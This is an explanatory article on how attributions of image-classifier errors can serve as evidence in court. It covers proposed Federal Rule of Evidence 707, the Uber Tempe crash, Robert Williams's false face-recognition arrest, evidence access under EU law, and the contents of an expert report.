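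The correction test does well on the first factor because the other side can repeat the same edit on the same classifier. It is weaker on application to the case, since an entangled edit or an unsuitable masking value can produce a misleading result. ReX has a detailed published procedure but no published error rate on errors with planted causes. A saliency map is easier to challenge, because a lawyer could cite Clark and colleagues, who found that several methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

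Rule 702 covers witnesses who give expert opinions. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule does not clearly apply when a party presents the output of an AI system without an expert. His example is a face recognition result offered by someone who ran the system but has no idea how it works. The committee he chairs, which advises on changes to the federal evidence rules, drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence.

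Public comments on the draft were divided. Civil liberties and bar groups told the committee that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the rule could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of experts would favour richer parties.

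The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists questions for judges to consider, and several are also useful for assessing an attribution:

- Is the training data representative of the people in the case?
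- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- Which records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce the output?
- Have independent evaluators tested the system, and does the opposing party have access to it?

Under the note, a court should also usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it. The party offering the system's output can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to admit a result, but it would not help a court decide why the system made a particular error, because a low average error rate does not show what caused the errors that did occur.

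Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to seek another round of public comment yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at a hearing on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. ReX illustrates the difficulty, since it is a conventional search program that gets its results by querying a neural network. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

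For now, a party using an attribution in federal court would be wise to present it through an expert who can defend the method. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), AI output offered without an expert usually has to meet only the rules on relevance and authenticity. Such output is easier to admit, but a heat map that nobody explains may not persuade a judge or jury.

Other jurisdictions are choosing different rules. In Ontario, a committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal on AI output in expert reports. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) says the proposal would require disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts used.

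### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Like an image classifier, it assigned labels to objects, and some of those labels were wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2019. Investigators used the car's recorded sensor data and Uber's account of its software to reconstruct the last seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and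 with each change the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. When it recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, another design choice delayed its response by a second.

The records therefore showed two faults. Wrong labels made the system worse at predicting her path, and its response was deliberately delayed after it had detected the danger. Finding the sensor readings that led to the label "bicycle" would have explained more about the first fault, but nothing about the delay.

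Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through updated software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This test changed the product and kept the scene the same, which is the comparison a product liability claim needs. But Uber had an interest in the result, and because the update contained many changes, the replay could not show which of them accounted for the earlier braking.

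The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Even a detailed explanation of the labelling errors would not have shown how to divide responsibility between the operator and the company.

An accident report also has a different purpose from a court judgment. Federal law bars parties from using the NTSB's final report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, although they may use its investigators' factual reports. A claimant in a similar case would need an expert to analyse the underlying records independently.

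### A false face match in Detroit

Robert Williams's case was mainly about the link between label and decision. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. The state police had used face recognition to compare a still from the shop's surveillance video with a database of photographs, and the search had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. Such a search returns a list of similar faces, not a single label, and a person chooses from the list.

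Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only on the video. A line-up like this is a poor check on a face match, because the search has already selected someone who resembles the person on the video. The face match and her identification appeared to support each other, but both came from the same image.

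Prosecutors dropped the case, and Williams sued the city. The lawsuit traced the wrongful arrest through records of the search, the line-up and the warrant application, and through testimony from the people involved. The parties settled in June 2024, so no trial court had to decide why the software had ranked Williams's photograph among the matches. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly followed one.

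An expert could have tested whether the poor lighting or the thief's cap contributed to the error by editing them in the still and measuring how the similarity score changed. The result might have helped in a claim against the software's supplier. It would have added little to the claim against the police, which was that they should not have relied on a weak lead, whatever had caused it.

### Getting access to the evidence

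An expert needs the exact classifier, the original image and the records of what happened next, and different organisations often hold them:

| Material | What it is needed for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier version and preprocessing code | Reproducing the error and running edits | The developer or its cloud provider |
| The original image file | Every test of the disputed error | The device's owner, the organisation using it, or the cloud provider |
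| Logs of labels, confidence scores and times | Checking that the rerun matches the event | The developer or the organisation using the system |
| The controller's rules and thresholds | Linking the label to the decision | The manufacturer of the whole product |
| Training data and earlier test results | Finding a shortcut and showing that the developer could have found it | The developer or its data supplier |
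| The camera itself | Checking for dirt, damage or a changed position | The owner, an insurer or the police |

Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could prevent a developer from handing over millions of unlabelled log entries. Defendants can request evidence from claimants too, such as the camera.

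The directive does not specify whether "evidence" includes running new images through a classifier. A claimant can argue that it should, because a document describing the classifier can't show how it responds to an edited photograph. As a compromise, a neutral expert could run the tests on the developer's computers and share only the inputs and outputs. This would allow the correction test while keeping the network's parameters secret. A developer who refuses all access after a court orders it risks a presumption that the product was defective.

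In the United States, parties can usually obtain relevant material through pre-trial discovery, though their opponents can raise similar objections about cost and secrecy. According to the National Law Review's article on forensic tools, vendors are often reluctant to reveal their methods, error rates and training data.

Time may be a greater obstacle to getting evidence than secrecy. The AI Act will require developers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A claimant under the directive has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The logs may be deleted long before that deadline, and developers regularly replace classifiers. A lawyer should send a written request to preserve the model version, image, logs and camera as soon as a dispute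 seems likely.

### What the expert report should contain

A report written for a court has to connect the technical result to the legal question. It should contain:

1. **The question.** State the result to explain, such as the gate closing, and whether the court has asked for a but-for cause, part of a sufficient set or a defect in the product.
2. **The error.** Give the correct label, who determined it, and whether they knew the classifier's answer.
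3. **The materials.** Identify the classifier version, image file, preprocessing and logs, and say whether the rerun reproduced the original label and confidence.
4. **The method.** Describe the tool, edits, masking values and controls, when the expert chose them, and how well the method has found planted causes of the same kind.
5. **The results.** Report every test, including those that did not support the conclusion.
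6. **Other explanations.** Say which of the other side's suggested causes the expert tested, and with what changes.
7. **The later links.** Show whether the changed output would have changed the decision, and name the evidence that connects the decision to the harm.
8. **The limits.** State what the expert could not examine and which conclusions do not follow.

The expert should state the conclusion in terms of the tests, not as a legal verdict. For the man at the gate, an expert might write that replacing the snow with bare ground raised the share of "husky" labels from 12 to 70 percent, that the gate would have stayed open for each of those labels, and that most networks retrained on balanced data labelled the original photograph correctly. The first two findings concern how this classifier and gate behaved, and the third concerns whether a better product was possible. The court decides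 whether people were entitled to expect that better product.

If the developer has deleted the classifier, the expert may have to rely on old test results, surviving logs and error rates for similar photographs. The expert should say that this evidence supports only a probability about the disputed error, not a direct finding. The reason for the deletion may also matter, since a court can sometimes draw conclusions against a party that destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep.
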